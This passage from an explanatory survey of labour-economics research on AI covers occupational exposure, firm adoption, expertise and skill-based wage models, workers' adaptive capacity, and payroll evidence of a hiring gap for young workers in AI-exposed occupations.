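The two offsetting effects nearly cancel the direct one. The direct effect alone would have cut the highest-paid occupations' share of employment by about 7% over five years. But these occupations' exposure to AI is more concentrated, and they tend to be at firms that use AI heavily and grow faster. With both effects included, their share rose by about 3%. For the middle 60% of the pay scale, the net effect was close to zero.

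The net effects for particular occupations were larger. Business and financial occupations lost about 2.2% of their employment share, and legal occupations gained 7.6%. Food preparation lost 4.6%, although its tasks had little exposure to AI, because restaurants rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly than firms that did. No exposure score could have predicted this loss. Across the occupations studied, AI explains roughly 14–16% of the differences in employment growth.

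The direct effect of exposure is better established than the offsetting effect of concentration. In simple comparisons that do not use the recruitment data, a rise in average exposure cuts employment by 6–9%, while a rise in concentration raises it by only 1–2%. With the recruitment data, the concentration effect is about five times as large. Hampole and colleagues attribute the gap to measurement error, because many firms have only a few AI uses from which to calculate concentration. That is plausible, but the size of the offset still depends heavily on the statistical method.

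These results changed little when Hampole and colleagues changed their method. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, they predicted a company's AI adoption from the firms it usually hired from, not from universities. They estimated effects of about −14% and +8%, almost the same as in the later version. The fall in adverts' mentions of exposed skills changed more, from 4.5% in the first version to 2% in the later one.

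Some of the 6.8 points may also be sales that AI-using firms took from competitors that did not adopt AI, rather than growth in the whole economy. Like other comparisons between groups, the study cannot show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. Its data end in 2023, before generative AI could have had much effect on firms. The authors expect the same forces to operate with newer systems, but acknowledge that these will expose different tasks.

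### Which past technologies cut demand

Three of the same economists and Huben Liu applied the two statistics to a much longer period in *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025), which compares American patents since the mid-nineteenth century with the tasks of census occupations. Official descriptions of workers' tasks go back only to 1939, so the researchers used a language model with web search to write task lists for every decade from 1850 to 2010. The lists they checked against official ones were similar, but lists for the early decades could not be checked this way.

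Over ten years, employment grew 11–13 percentage points less in occupations whose average exposure was one standard deviation higher. More concentrated exposure offset about half of this, as in the study of AI. The estimates are weak for 1880–1920, when census categories changed and immigration and railways transformed the labour market. The offset from concentration also shrinks sharply once the researchers account for how much manual and cognitive work each occupation involved, so it may partly reflect the type of work rather than workers' ability to shift their time.

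The kind of task made a consistent difference:

- **Manual tasks.** Exposure went with falling employment throughout the period after 1910. One warp-tying machine for textile mills could replace about 15 hand operators.
- **Cognitive tasks.** From 1910 to 1970, exposure went with rising employment. A patent for a calculating machine, for example, matched accountants' work on financial statements, which it probably helped them to do. From 1960 to 2020, as computers spread, exposure went with falling employment.
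- **Interpersonal tasks.** Exposure had no clear link to employment in either period.

The number of inventions in a field was a poor guide to its effect on workers. Between 1920 and 1980, chemicals and electronics produced many patents that matched few workers' tasks, while machines for mechanising physical work accounted for a much larger share of the exposure than of the patents.

Industries with one standard deviation more growth in relevant patents also had 8–10 percentage points more employment growth over a decade, for all occupations in the industry. This resembles the growth of firms that adopted AI, but the patent measure doesn't show whether the inventions were used.

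Young people choosing other careers explains only part of the decline of exposed occupations. Over ten years, an increase in average exposure was associated with a fall in relative employment of about 11 percentage points for people aged 46–65 at the start and about 7 points for those aged 26–45. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that new technology makes older skills obsolete. Gains from concentrated exposure were largest for the youngest workers already in the occupation, who may find it easier to change what they do.

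### Numbers that a forecast has to borrow

Schmidt and colleagues also used their model to forecast AI's effects over the next decade, assuming that AI can do cognitive tasks that take less than a year to learn, and half as much of those that take one to five years. They forecast that demand for the most educated occupations will fall by 0.65% a year relative to the least educated, reversing the pattern of the twentieth century. When they used the 2023 exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* instead, the forecast fall was 1.21% a year.

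The task data are only one of the forecast's inputs. The others come from earlier technologies:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How easily firms switch between occupations | 1.34 | A study of earlier capital equipment |
| How easily AI replaces labour within a task | 4.63 | Patents and employment since 1910 |
| How fast AI gets cheaper | 14% a year | Computer hardware, 1984–2015 |

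The first two inputs are elasticities of substitution, like those in the task model. Any of these numbers could be badly wrong for AI. The forecast also leaves out new tasks and predicts only how occupations fare relative to one another.

Estimating the headcount for one occupation would require still more information. Bessen listed the response of demand to AI as a question for future research, and argued that the elasticity of demand would probably change little over ten or twenty years if AI served the same markets as earlier computer systems. But if AI cuts the price of a service by 90%, an elasticity estimated from a 10% cut may be a poor guide, because most customers may already have as much of the service as they want before the price falls that far. Demand for new services is even harder to estimate because they have no past sales.

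Firm growth is just as hard to use in a forecast, because some of it may come at rivals' expense.

Adoption costs determine whether firms save any time. Imas and Shukla point out that fitting AI into an existing organisation is expensive, and Hampole and colleagues cite surveys of what holds firms back. In one Census Bureau survey, firms with 8.8% of employment cited a lack of knowledge about what AI can do, 4.6% cited high costs and 3.6% a shortage of skilled workers. In an earlier survey of firms that were already testing AI, 36% said that a lack of available talent had held them back. A forecast needs an estimate of how much money a firm would have to save before it adopted AI, but these surveys record only the obstacles managers noticed.

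## What skills and workers add as units of analysis

A forecast of how many accountants firms will need does not show what happens to an individual accountant whose tasks change. One may keep the job and earn more, another may keep it and earn less, and a third may leave for a different occupation. To tell these workers apart, researchers need information about them, such as their skills, their savings and the other jobs they could do.

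### Why pay for a task can rise while its workers lose

Economists often estimate what a year of schooling is worth by comparing the pay of people with more and less of it. Autor warns that using the same method for tasks, to estimate how much more people earn for doing more analysis or more customer service, can mislead. People mostly finish their schooling before they start work, but the tasks they do depend on what each kind of work pays at the time and on what else they could do.

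Suppose people without a degree prepare tax returns for $20 an hour. New software makes graduates much faster at this work, so firms give it to graduates who earn $32. The people who used to prepare the returns compete for other work and earn $18. A researcher who followed the task would find that pay rose by 60%, while one who followed people without a degree would find that it fell by 10%. Something like this may have happened in clerical and production work, where Autor notes that the share of graduates rose as employment fell.

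The argument also applies to Autor and Handel's survey, in which people who did more work with data earned about 8% more than others in the same occupation. Those people may have had skills that would have earned them more anyway. An employer who gave everyone more data work might not have to pay them 8% more.

Autor therefore thinks that comparing pay across skill groups may reveal more about wages than comparing it across tasks. But a degree is a crude measure of skill, and it cannot show which graduates gain and which lose when software takes over part of their work.

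### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Pay can move in opposite directions in two occupations that lose the same share of their tasks to software. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, attribute this to how difficult the lost tasks were compared with the rest of the job. They assume that people can do any task up to their own level of expertise but none above it, and that everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over.

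If software takes over the easy tasks, people in the occupation spend more of the day on the hard ones. Fewer people qualify for that work, so pay rises, and employment falls relative to other occupations. If software takes over the hard tasks, people with less expertise can enter the occupation. Employment then grows, and the added competition tends to lower pay even though each worker produces more, as Autor and Thompson (2026) explain in *Beyond Job Displacement*.

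Course slides from MIT (2026) apply this to an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. Productivity rises whichever tasks are lost. If they are the expert tasks, employment rises and wages stay flat or fall, but if they are the inexpert tasks, wages rise and employment stays flat or falls. A score that only counts tasks would be 25% in both cases.

Autor and Thompson's main example compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine work in 1980 that computers could later do. For accounting clerks, this included recording transactions and reconciling bank statements, and the work that remained was mostly solving problems that require specialised knowledge. For inventory clerks, it included checking stock against specifications and computing prices, and the work that remained was mostly counting, weighing and stocking. The pay figures below are adjusted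 for inflation.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while their number fell by 31%. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while their number almost tripled. Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980 but about a third less by 2018.

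Other explanations are possible. Warehouses and online shops may have needed more inventory clerks whatever computers did to the job. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that there may be fewer accounting clerks because the remaining ones work faster and can meet all the demand for bookkeeping. Bessen described the same process for cotton. Autor and Thompson's model rules it out by assuming that demand is elastic.

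To test the theory more widely, they compared the tasks of 303 occupations in a 1977 government dictionary of occupations with those in O*NET in 2018. They used software to match tasks with similar meanings and counted unmatched tasks as removed or added. File clerks, for example, lost the task of operating a keypunch and gained the task of entering data into computer systems.

They measured expertise from the words in each task description. A word like "elasticity" is rare and appears mostly in one field, so a description that contains it probably refers to specialist work. "Pernicious" is also rare, but writers in many fields use it, so it is weaker evidence of expertise. Occupations whose descriptions scored one standard deviation higher paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018. The measure works badly for managers because their descriptions consist of vague phrases such as "improve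 efficiency".

The researchers then estimated how changes in an occupation's tasks were related to its pay and employment between 1980 and 2018:

| Change in the occupation's tasks | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

Pay and employment rise together when an occupation gains tasks, as the ordinary task model predicts, but they move in opposite directions when its tasks come to require more expertise. The theory is better at predicting the likely direction of change than its size. Changes in expertise alone explain only about 4% of the differences between occupations in wage growth and about 2% of the differences in employment growth.

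Average pay also doesn't show who gained. The average for accounting clerks may rise because employers pay the same people more, or because the least qualified clerks left. Autor and Thompson find signs of both but cannot separate the two effects with any confidence.

Whether AI raises or lowers pay in an occupation would then depend on which tasks it takes over. Computers mostly removed routine tasks, which tended to be the easier part of a job. A language model that drafts contracts may remove the harder part. The theory has some early support. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) cites a study of job adverts in 39 countries in which wages rose slightly after ChatGPT's launch for jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed to AI.

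### Same job, different skills

The expertise theory ranks all workers on one scale, but a lawyer can be excellent with documents and poor with clients. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, give each worker a separate skill level for each task. They ask who gains and loses when AI changes the mix of tasks in a job.

In their model, each task has a weight equal to the share of time people in the occupation spend on it. When AI takes over a task, people spread the time it frees over their other tasks in proportion to the existing weights. Suppose four tasks take 20%, 40%, 10% and 30% of the time. If AI takes over the task with a weight of 20%, the others rise to 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%. The change in a worker's pay is then roughly

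weight of the automated task × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

plus an effect that is the same for everyone in the occupation.

Two hypothetical lawyers each spend 20% of their time on document review. Each lawyer's productivity is measured relative to that of a typical lawyer.

| Lawyer | Document review | Average of other tasks | Overall, before AI | Overall, after AI |
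|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good with documents | +50% | +10% | +18% | +10% |
| Good with clients | −10% | +25% | +18% | +25% |

Both lawyers have the same exposure score, and they earn the same salary before AI arrives. When AI takes over document review, the salary of the lawyer who is good with documents falls from 18% to 10% above a typical lawyer's, a cut of about 7%. The salary of the lawyer who is good with clients rises from 18% to 25% above, a gain of about 6%. A single exposure score for all lawyers could not predict both results.

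Freund and Mann cannot observe these skills, so they infer them from people's careers. Their example uses economists and software engineers. Suppose software engineers only code, economists spend half their time coding and half writing papers, and one person has worked as both. If that person earned 20% more than a typical engineer, their coding skill is about 20% above typical. If they also earned 30% more than a typical economist, their writing skill must be about 40% above typical, because the average of 20 and 40 is 30. If the person has only ever been an economist, Freund and Mann infer that their coding was not good enough to make software engineering the better choice.

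The researchers did this for many workers at once, using a survey that has followed the same Americans since 1979. They estimated the distribution of skills that made the observed wages and job choices most likely. They also grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 types and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each type. Only 2% of occupations spent more than half their time on a single type of task.

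To apply the model to AI, they used the 2023 exposure scores to decide which tasks language models would automate, so their results depend on those scores. The most exposed tasks involve processing information, which is common in office and administrative jobs. In the 2025 version, people who had chosen these jobs because they were good at processing information lost the most, and they tended to leave and earn less elsewhere. Colleagues who were better at customer service or coordination stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to people who moved into these occupations after AI took over the tasks that had kept them out.

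Average pay in the most exposed occupations rose in this simulation, mainly because different people now did the work. Someone who looked only at the occupation would have concluded that clerks gained from AI, even though many of the original clerks were worse off.

The 2025 version held the prices of what each occupation produces fixed. In June 2026 slides under the same title, Freund and Mann (2026) let these prices adjust and reported three main results:

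- **Exposure.** Moderate exposure raises a worker's pay on average, because it frees time for the tasks they do best. High exposure lowers it, because AI takes over the tasks they do best.
- **Skills.** Social skills and skilled manual work become more valuable, and analytical skills become less valuable.
- **Inequality.** Low earners gain slightly more than high earners, because analytical skills are more common among high earners. The differences amount to a few per cent of pay at most.

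In the newer version, unlike the earlier one, the largest gains and losses are both among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Some of those who lose cannot easily make up the loss by changing jobs, because AI has also reduced what they could earn in the jobs they would be most likely to move to.

Who wins and who loses depends on how often the same person has both analytical and social skills. Freund and Mann estimate a correlation of 0.10 between the two, while earlier studies found values from 0.1 to 0.7. If the true figure is nearer the top of that range, many analysts also have the social skills that AI makes more valuable, and their losses would be smaller than the model suggests.

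### When AI makes a task need less skill

AI can also change who is able to do a task without taking over the task itself. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) call this simplification in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. Suppose an experienced support agent resolves ten calls an hour and a new one resolves five. With AI suggesting answers, the experienced agent resolves eleven and the new one eight. Both are more productive, but the experienced agent's advantage has shrunk from 100% to under 40%.

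Two experiments provide evidence for simplification. Steele and Cruz describe a study of about 5,000 call-centre workers in which AI-generated scripts raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14%, with larger gains for less skilled workers. In another experiment with 453 professionals doing writing tasks, ChatGPT also helped the weaker writers most. Both experiments compare people who already do the same job, so they do not show that someone from another occupation could do the job with AI, which is the larger effect in Althoff and Reichardt's model.

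The model allows AI to automate, augment and simplify tasks. Unlike Freund and Mann's model, it uses measured skills, five in all, and lets people learn on the job. People learn by doing tasks that demand more skill than they have, so they learn less from simpler tasks.

In the middle scenario of three for AI progress, average wages rise by 28% and the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile pay falls by 24%. For example, a ratio of 5 would fall to 3.8. Simplification causes most of the fall in inequality, and automation and augmentation cause most of the rise in average pay.

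These figures assume that everyone uses AI, but less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it. When the researchers added costs of adoption, estimated from current use, the results changed greatly:

| Result in the middle scenario | Everyone uses AI | Adoption is costly, especially for the less skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Average wage | +28% | +0.3% |
| Ratio of high to low pay | −24% | −15% |

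In the last column, low earners still catch up, but average pay hardly grows. The forecast for average wages therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly workers adopt AI, which a list of tasks does not show. Current adoption may also be a poor guide to the cost of using AI in a few years.

As in the expertise theory, the occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls the most, because simplifying the work lets more people do it. Administrative occupations shrink, while construction and manufacturing become more important. Engineering and architecture degrees gain value, while law, political science and philosophy degrees lose value.

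The two models agree that AI narrows pay differences, but Freund and Mann find only a small effect. The models disagree about which skills lose value. Freund and Mann find that analytical skills lose value and social skills gain it. Althoff and Reichardt find that verbal skills lose the most, while mathematical and manual skills keep much of their value. These findings would lead to different advice for a student choosing between mathematics and a subject built on talking to people.

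### Skills that nobody observes

Some of that disagreement may come from how each team divides up skills. "Analytical" skill in one model includes work that draws on both verbal and mathematical skill in the other. There is no agreed list of skills or tasks, and the official scales do not settle the matter. Autor gives the example of "systems evaluation", one of 400 rating scales in the 2009 version of O*NET. Understanding why a client is unhappy with a product counts as level 4, and evaluating the performance of a computer system counts as level 6. In a review, the US National Research Council could not see how any clear measure would establish that either was harder.

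Both models also use the same survey of Americans born between 1957 and 1964, so their agreement about inequality is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. The skills of people now in their sixties may be a poor guide to those of people starting work today.

The hardest quantity to estimate is what people would earn in jobs they don't have. Forecasts of who loses from AI need it, because displaced workers move to other work. Autor contrasts this with a study of American farmland, in which the economists Arnaud Costinot and Dave Donaldson used agronomic data to estimate how much of every crop each plot would yield, including crops nobody had planted there. No such data exist for people. Someone who has never worked as a software engineer may lack the skill, dislike the work or live in the wrong place. Freund and Mann allow for personal preferences, but only by assuming how they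 vary.

Autor suggests a partial solution. If technology changes work gradually, most people move only to jobs similar to their own, so researchers need estimates only for those jobs. This helps less if AI changes many kinds of office work within a few years.

### How much skill carries over to a new occupation

Records of people who changed occupation show how much people lose by moving. *How General is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2008) compares a carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker with one who becomes a baker. The cabinet maker can still use much of what they learned as a carpenter because the tasks are similar. Gathmann and Schönberg call this kind of skill task-specific human capital. It is useful wherever people do similar tasks and loses its value elsewhere.

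In the simplest version of their model, there are only analytical and manual tasks, and

share of skill that carries over = 1 − |old weight on analytical tasks − new weight on analytical tasks|

Someone who moves from a job that is 75% analytical to one that is 50% analytical keeps 75% of the skill, while someone who moves from purely analytical to purely manual work keeps none.

Gathmann and Schönberg applied a more detailed measure of the distance between occupations to German social security records, which cover more than 100,000 workers from 1975 to 2001, and to surveys of what people in each occupation do. Bakers and cooks were very similar, while the most distant move was from banker to unskilled construction worker. People moved to similar occupations far more often than they would by chance, and they moved to closer occupations as they gained experience. The published version, Gathmann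 and Schönberg (2010), attributes up to 52% of wage growth to task-specific skill.

In the 2008 draft, people who lost their jobs and found work in a similar occupation earned 12% less than before. Those who had to move to a very dissimilar occupation lost almost three times as much. Two clerks with the same exposure score could therefore face very different losses, depending on which other jobs are available nearby.

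Evidence from Finland gives less support to the idea of distance between jobs. Kauhanen and Riukula (2019), in *The Costs of Job Loss and Task Usage*, found that the distance between a worker's old job and other jobs no longer mattered once they accounted for how much manual, abstract, routine and social work the old job involved. People from jobs with many social tasks lost less, and people from routine jobs lost more of their wages. The tasks in a worker's old job may therefore predict their losses better than its distance from other occupations.

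With AI, moving to a similar job could also protect workers less than it did in the German data. Similar occupations share tasks, so if AI takes over drafting and record-keeping, it does so in most of the jobs a clerk could easily move to. This is how workers become trapped in Freund and Mann's model.

### Who could cope with losing a job

People also differ in how well they can withstand a job loss. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations, which employ about 96% of American workers. It combines four measures with equal weight:

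- **Savings.** The typical worker's money and investments, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt.
- **Transferable skills.** How similar the occupation's skills and activities are to those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- **Local jobs.** How densely employment is concentrated in the areas where the occupation's workers live.
- **Age.** The share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

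The researchers then compared the index with the 2023 exposure scores. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in occupations in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity. Most of these do clerical and administrative work. Occupations with almost identical exposure can be at opposite ends of the index, where 100 is the highest score:

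| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |

A government that used exposure alone to decide where to send help would treat marketing managers and secretaries alike. Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* argues that forecasts of disruption should also include workers' capacity to adapt. Including it changes which places look most vulnerable. The share of workers with high exposure and low capacity is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and governments employ many clerks, and below average in San Jose, Seattle and San Francisco.

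The index measures how much a job loss might harm a worker, not how likely it is. It also combines different kinds of harm. According to the studies that Manning and Aguirre review, savings let people search longer and keep up their spending, but have little effect on the wage in their next job. The evidence on education is mixed. In one study, displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for high-school dropouts, while another found smaller losses among the better educated. Financial analysts might therefore cope well with losing their jobs and still lose a larger share of their pay than office clerks.

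Although the index describes workers, its unit is the occupation. A secretary with a paid-off mortgage, a working spouse and ten years of bookkeeping experience gets the same score as one with debts and no other skills. Telling them apart would require data on individuals.

The evidence behind the index also comes mostly from times when few people in an occupation lost their jobs at once. Manning and Aguirre point out that if many clerical workers moved into child care, which has little exposure to AI, they could change the prospects of everyone already working there.

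## What employment data by occupation show

Like Manning and Aguirre's index, most evidence on AI and employment describes occupations. Statistical offices count accountants and bookkeeping clerks, but none counts how many people process invoices or how many stopped doing so last year.

### The case for counting occupations

An accountant who stops entering invoices but keeps the position has new duties, while one whose firm abolishes the position loses a salary and, in the United States, often health insurance. Chicago Booth Review distinguishes tasks from jobs in the same way, describing reading a scan as a task and radiology as a job. Employers advertise for accountants and set their salaries, states license them, and universities offer degrees in accounting. A student considering such a degree needs a forecast for the whole occupation.

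Researchers can also use occupations to check what happened to employment. Payroll records and household surveys usually include a job title, which researchers can link to a person's age, pay and industry. Few records link tasks to pay. A task score is a judgement about what AI could do to accountants' work, so researchers need a count of accountants to see whether their number changed, though the count doesn't show why.

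### How official projections allow for AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year employment projections for each occupation. It first projects the labour force and the economy's output, and from these the number of workers each industry will need. It then divides each industry's workers among occupations, starting from their current shares. Analysts raise or lower a share if they expect new technology or business practices to change it. The result is

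projected jobs in an occupation = sum over industries of (projected industry employment × projected share of the occupation)

Suppose an industry employs 1 million people and 8% of them are bookkeeping clerks. If the Bureau expects the industry to grow by 5% and the clerks' share to fall to 7%, it projects 73,500 clerks, down from 80,000.

AI enters the Bureau's projections mainly through the shares. In 2025 the Bureau published case studies of how it had accounted for generative AI in its projections for 2023–2033. Analysts consider which of an occupation's main tasks AI can do, and whether demand for the work will grow anyway. They assume that firms will adopt AI gradually, as they did earlier technologies. Information about tasks therefore affects the forecast only through an analyst's judgement about a share. Assuming gradual adoption is risky, since the Bureau greatly underestimated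 how quickly bank tellers' jobs would disappear.

The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* summarises a study by Erik Vasilauskas and Mike Horrigan that compared these projections with the importance of 16 AI-susceptible tasks in each occupation. Employment is projected to grow in many highly exposed occupations, including accountants, engineers and information security analysts, and to decline for payroll clerks, data entry workers and customer service representatives. The comparison does not test the task measure, because the Bureau's analysts had already considered AI when they made the projections. Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison of observed exposure with the projections for 2024–2034 has the same weakness.

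### National totals and the missing white-collar jobs

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Labor Department also lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000. But unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The job total comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households. The rate can also fall because people stop looking for work.

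Some of the industries that seem most vulnerable to AI were looking for more staff in October. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that openings rose by 214,000 that month. They rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, so they must have fallen in the rest of the economy. The monthly hiring rate, however, stayed at its September level of 3.4%, and the layoff rate stayed at 1%, near its historic low.

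A low layoff rate does not rule out an effect of AI, since employment also falls if firms don't replace people who leave. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, examined this in a November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe its main results:

- The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path, there would be about 33.4 million, or 1.5 million more.
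- White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.
- In industries that use AI widely, the share of job adverts for entry-level positions was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. It barely changed in the economy as a whole.

The researchers conclude that firms never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off. The figure of 1.5 million comes from extending an earlier trend through the pandemic, and white-collar work might not have kept growing at that rate. The fall of 700,000 is firmer because it compares two counts, but some of it may be a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic. The researchers also mention higher interest rates as a possible cause. Their figures for job adverts are better evidence of an effect of AI because they compare industries that use it to different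 extents. These figures suggest that any effect falls mainly on people starting their careers.

### Young workers in the payroll records

The most detailed evidence on early careers comes from ADP, a company that processes pay for over 26 million workers at American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records for firms present in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They matched job titles to occupations, sorted the occupations into five groups using the 2023 exposure scores, and followed employment in each group by age. The changes below run from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

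| Age | Occupations | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | +6% |
| All | Most exposed fifth | +4% |
| 35–49 | Two most exposed fifths | +10% |
| 22–25 | Three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| 22–25 | Two most exposed fifths | −11% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Their main result is that employment of workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations would be much higher if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones:

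shortfall = 1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 19%

Employment in the exposed group fell by 11%, and the rest of the 19% shortfall comes from growth in the other group. The 19% is therefore not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

People aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the change in their employment barely affects the average for all ages. Fortune (2026) reports, from the same payroll data, that employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 0.2% for workers of all ages and by 3.8% for those aged 22–25 in the year to April 2026.

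The study's best-known figure, a 16% relative decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations, comes from an earlier version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used data to September 2025. The first version reported 13%. Both figures came from a statistical model that compared exposed and less exposed workers within the same firm, to remove the effect of anything that affected the whole firm. The 19% figure does not include that adjustment, so the difference between 16% and 19% does not measure how much the gap has grown. On the new measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

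In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say they changed measures because the plain comparison requires no modelling choices. They also acknowledge that the estimates within firms became more sensitive to the details of the method after they improved the matching of job titles and filled in missing ones. These estimates still point to a decline, but their precision varies with the sample. The researchers write that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

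The gap comes from hiring. After 2022, young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was no smaller than the one in the least exposed occupations. But the hiring rate fell further in the most exposed ones. This agrees with the Burning Glass researchers' conclusion that firms did not hire the missing workers in the first place. In California, however, Hyman and colleagues (2026) studied unemployment insurance claims and found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

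Employment is more closely related to how people use AI in an occupation than to how much they use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed automation, augmentation and total use together, using measures from the Anthropic Economic Index. Where the automation measure was one standard deviation higher, employment of workers aged 22–25 grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26–30 and smaller still for older groups. Neither of the other two measures had a clear relationship with young workers' employment, but employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where augmentation was higher. The automation result held with later releases of the Index.

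Pay moved much less than employment. Starting salaries for young workers had no clear relationship with exposure, but the records cover only base pay, and bonuses and shares are a large part of income in some of the most exposed occupations. Firms may also be slow to change salaries. Or AI may take over expert tasks in some occupations and inexpert tasks in others, so that the effects on pay that Autor and Thompson describe cancel out in the average.

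### Other explanations for the gap

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that interest rates may explain the fall in hiring, since rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler point to remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in sensitivity to interest rates, amount of remote work or share of graduates. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22–25, in percentage points.

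| Factors taken into account | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference. Construction, for example, is sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. The measure of interest-rate sensitivity is imperfect because it uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected office work. Remote work also explains little in the payroll records. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts and found that remote work explained much more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the payroll records, AI exposure still predicted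 a fall in the share of new hires who were young.

Controlling for the share of graduates cuts the gap by half or more. The estimate for the first group of firms is then only weakly significant, and the other three estimates in the last two rows are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be particularly good at work that relies on knowledge from books and lectures, in which case education is part of how AI affects employment and researchers should not control for it.

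These readings are hard to separate in the data. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations, so comparing the most and least exposed occupations largely means comparing graduates with non-graduates. Some evidence suggests the problem is not confined to graduates. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment of workers up to the age of 30 fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed.

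A separate objection is that exposed occupations were already declining. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank et al., 2026) makes this argument, and payroll records partly support it. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office work continued during the pandemic and much other work stopped. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and by November 2022 the gap was roughly back to its 2018–2019 level. The other 17 points came over more than three years after that. The end of the pandemic boom can explain the first part of the fall but not the second, though this doesn't show that AI caused the second part.

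William Rodgers and Alice Kassens of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attribute the gap to the business cycle. When firms hire and dismiss few people, those looking for a first job suffer more than those who already have one. Exposed occupations may be hit harder because more of their workers start at 22 or later, after a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among workers aged 18–21 and in jobs that do not require a degree, where people start work at similar ages however exposed the occupation is.

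The payroll firms may also be unusual, since ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference in growth between the most and least exposed fifths for the youngest workers was only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at about 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows exposed occupations growing faster. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey explain part of the gap. Until researchers explain the rest, the 19% is better evidence about offices at established firms than about the whole economy. If young people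 found similar work at small firms outside the sample, the payroll records would not include them.

### Denmark and other studies

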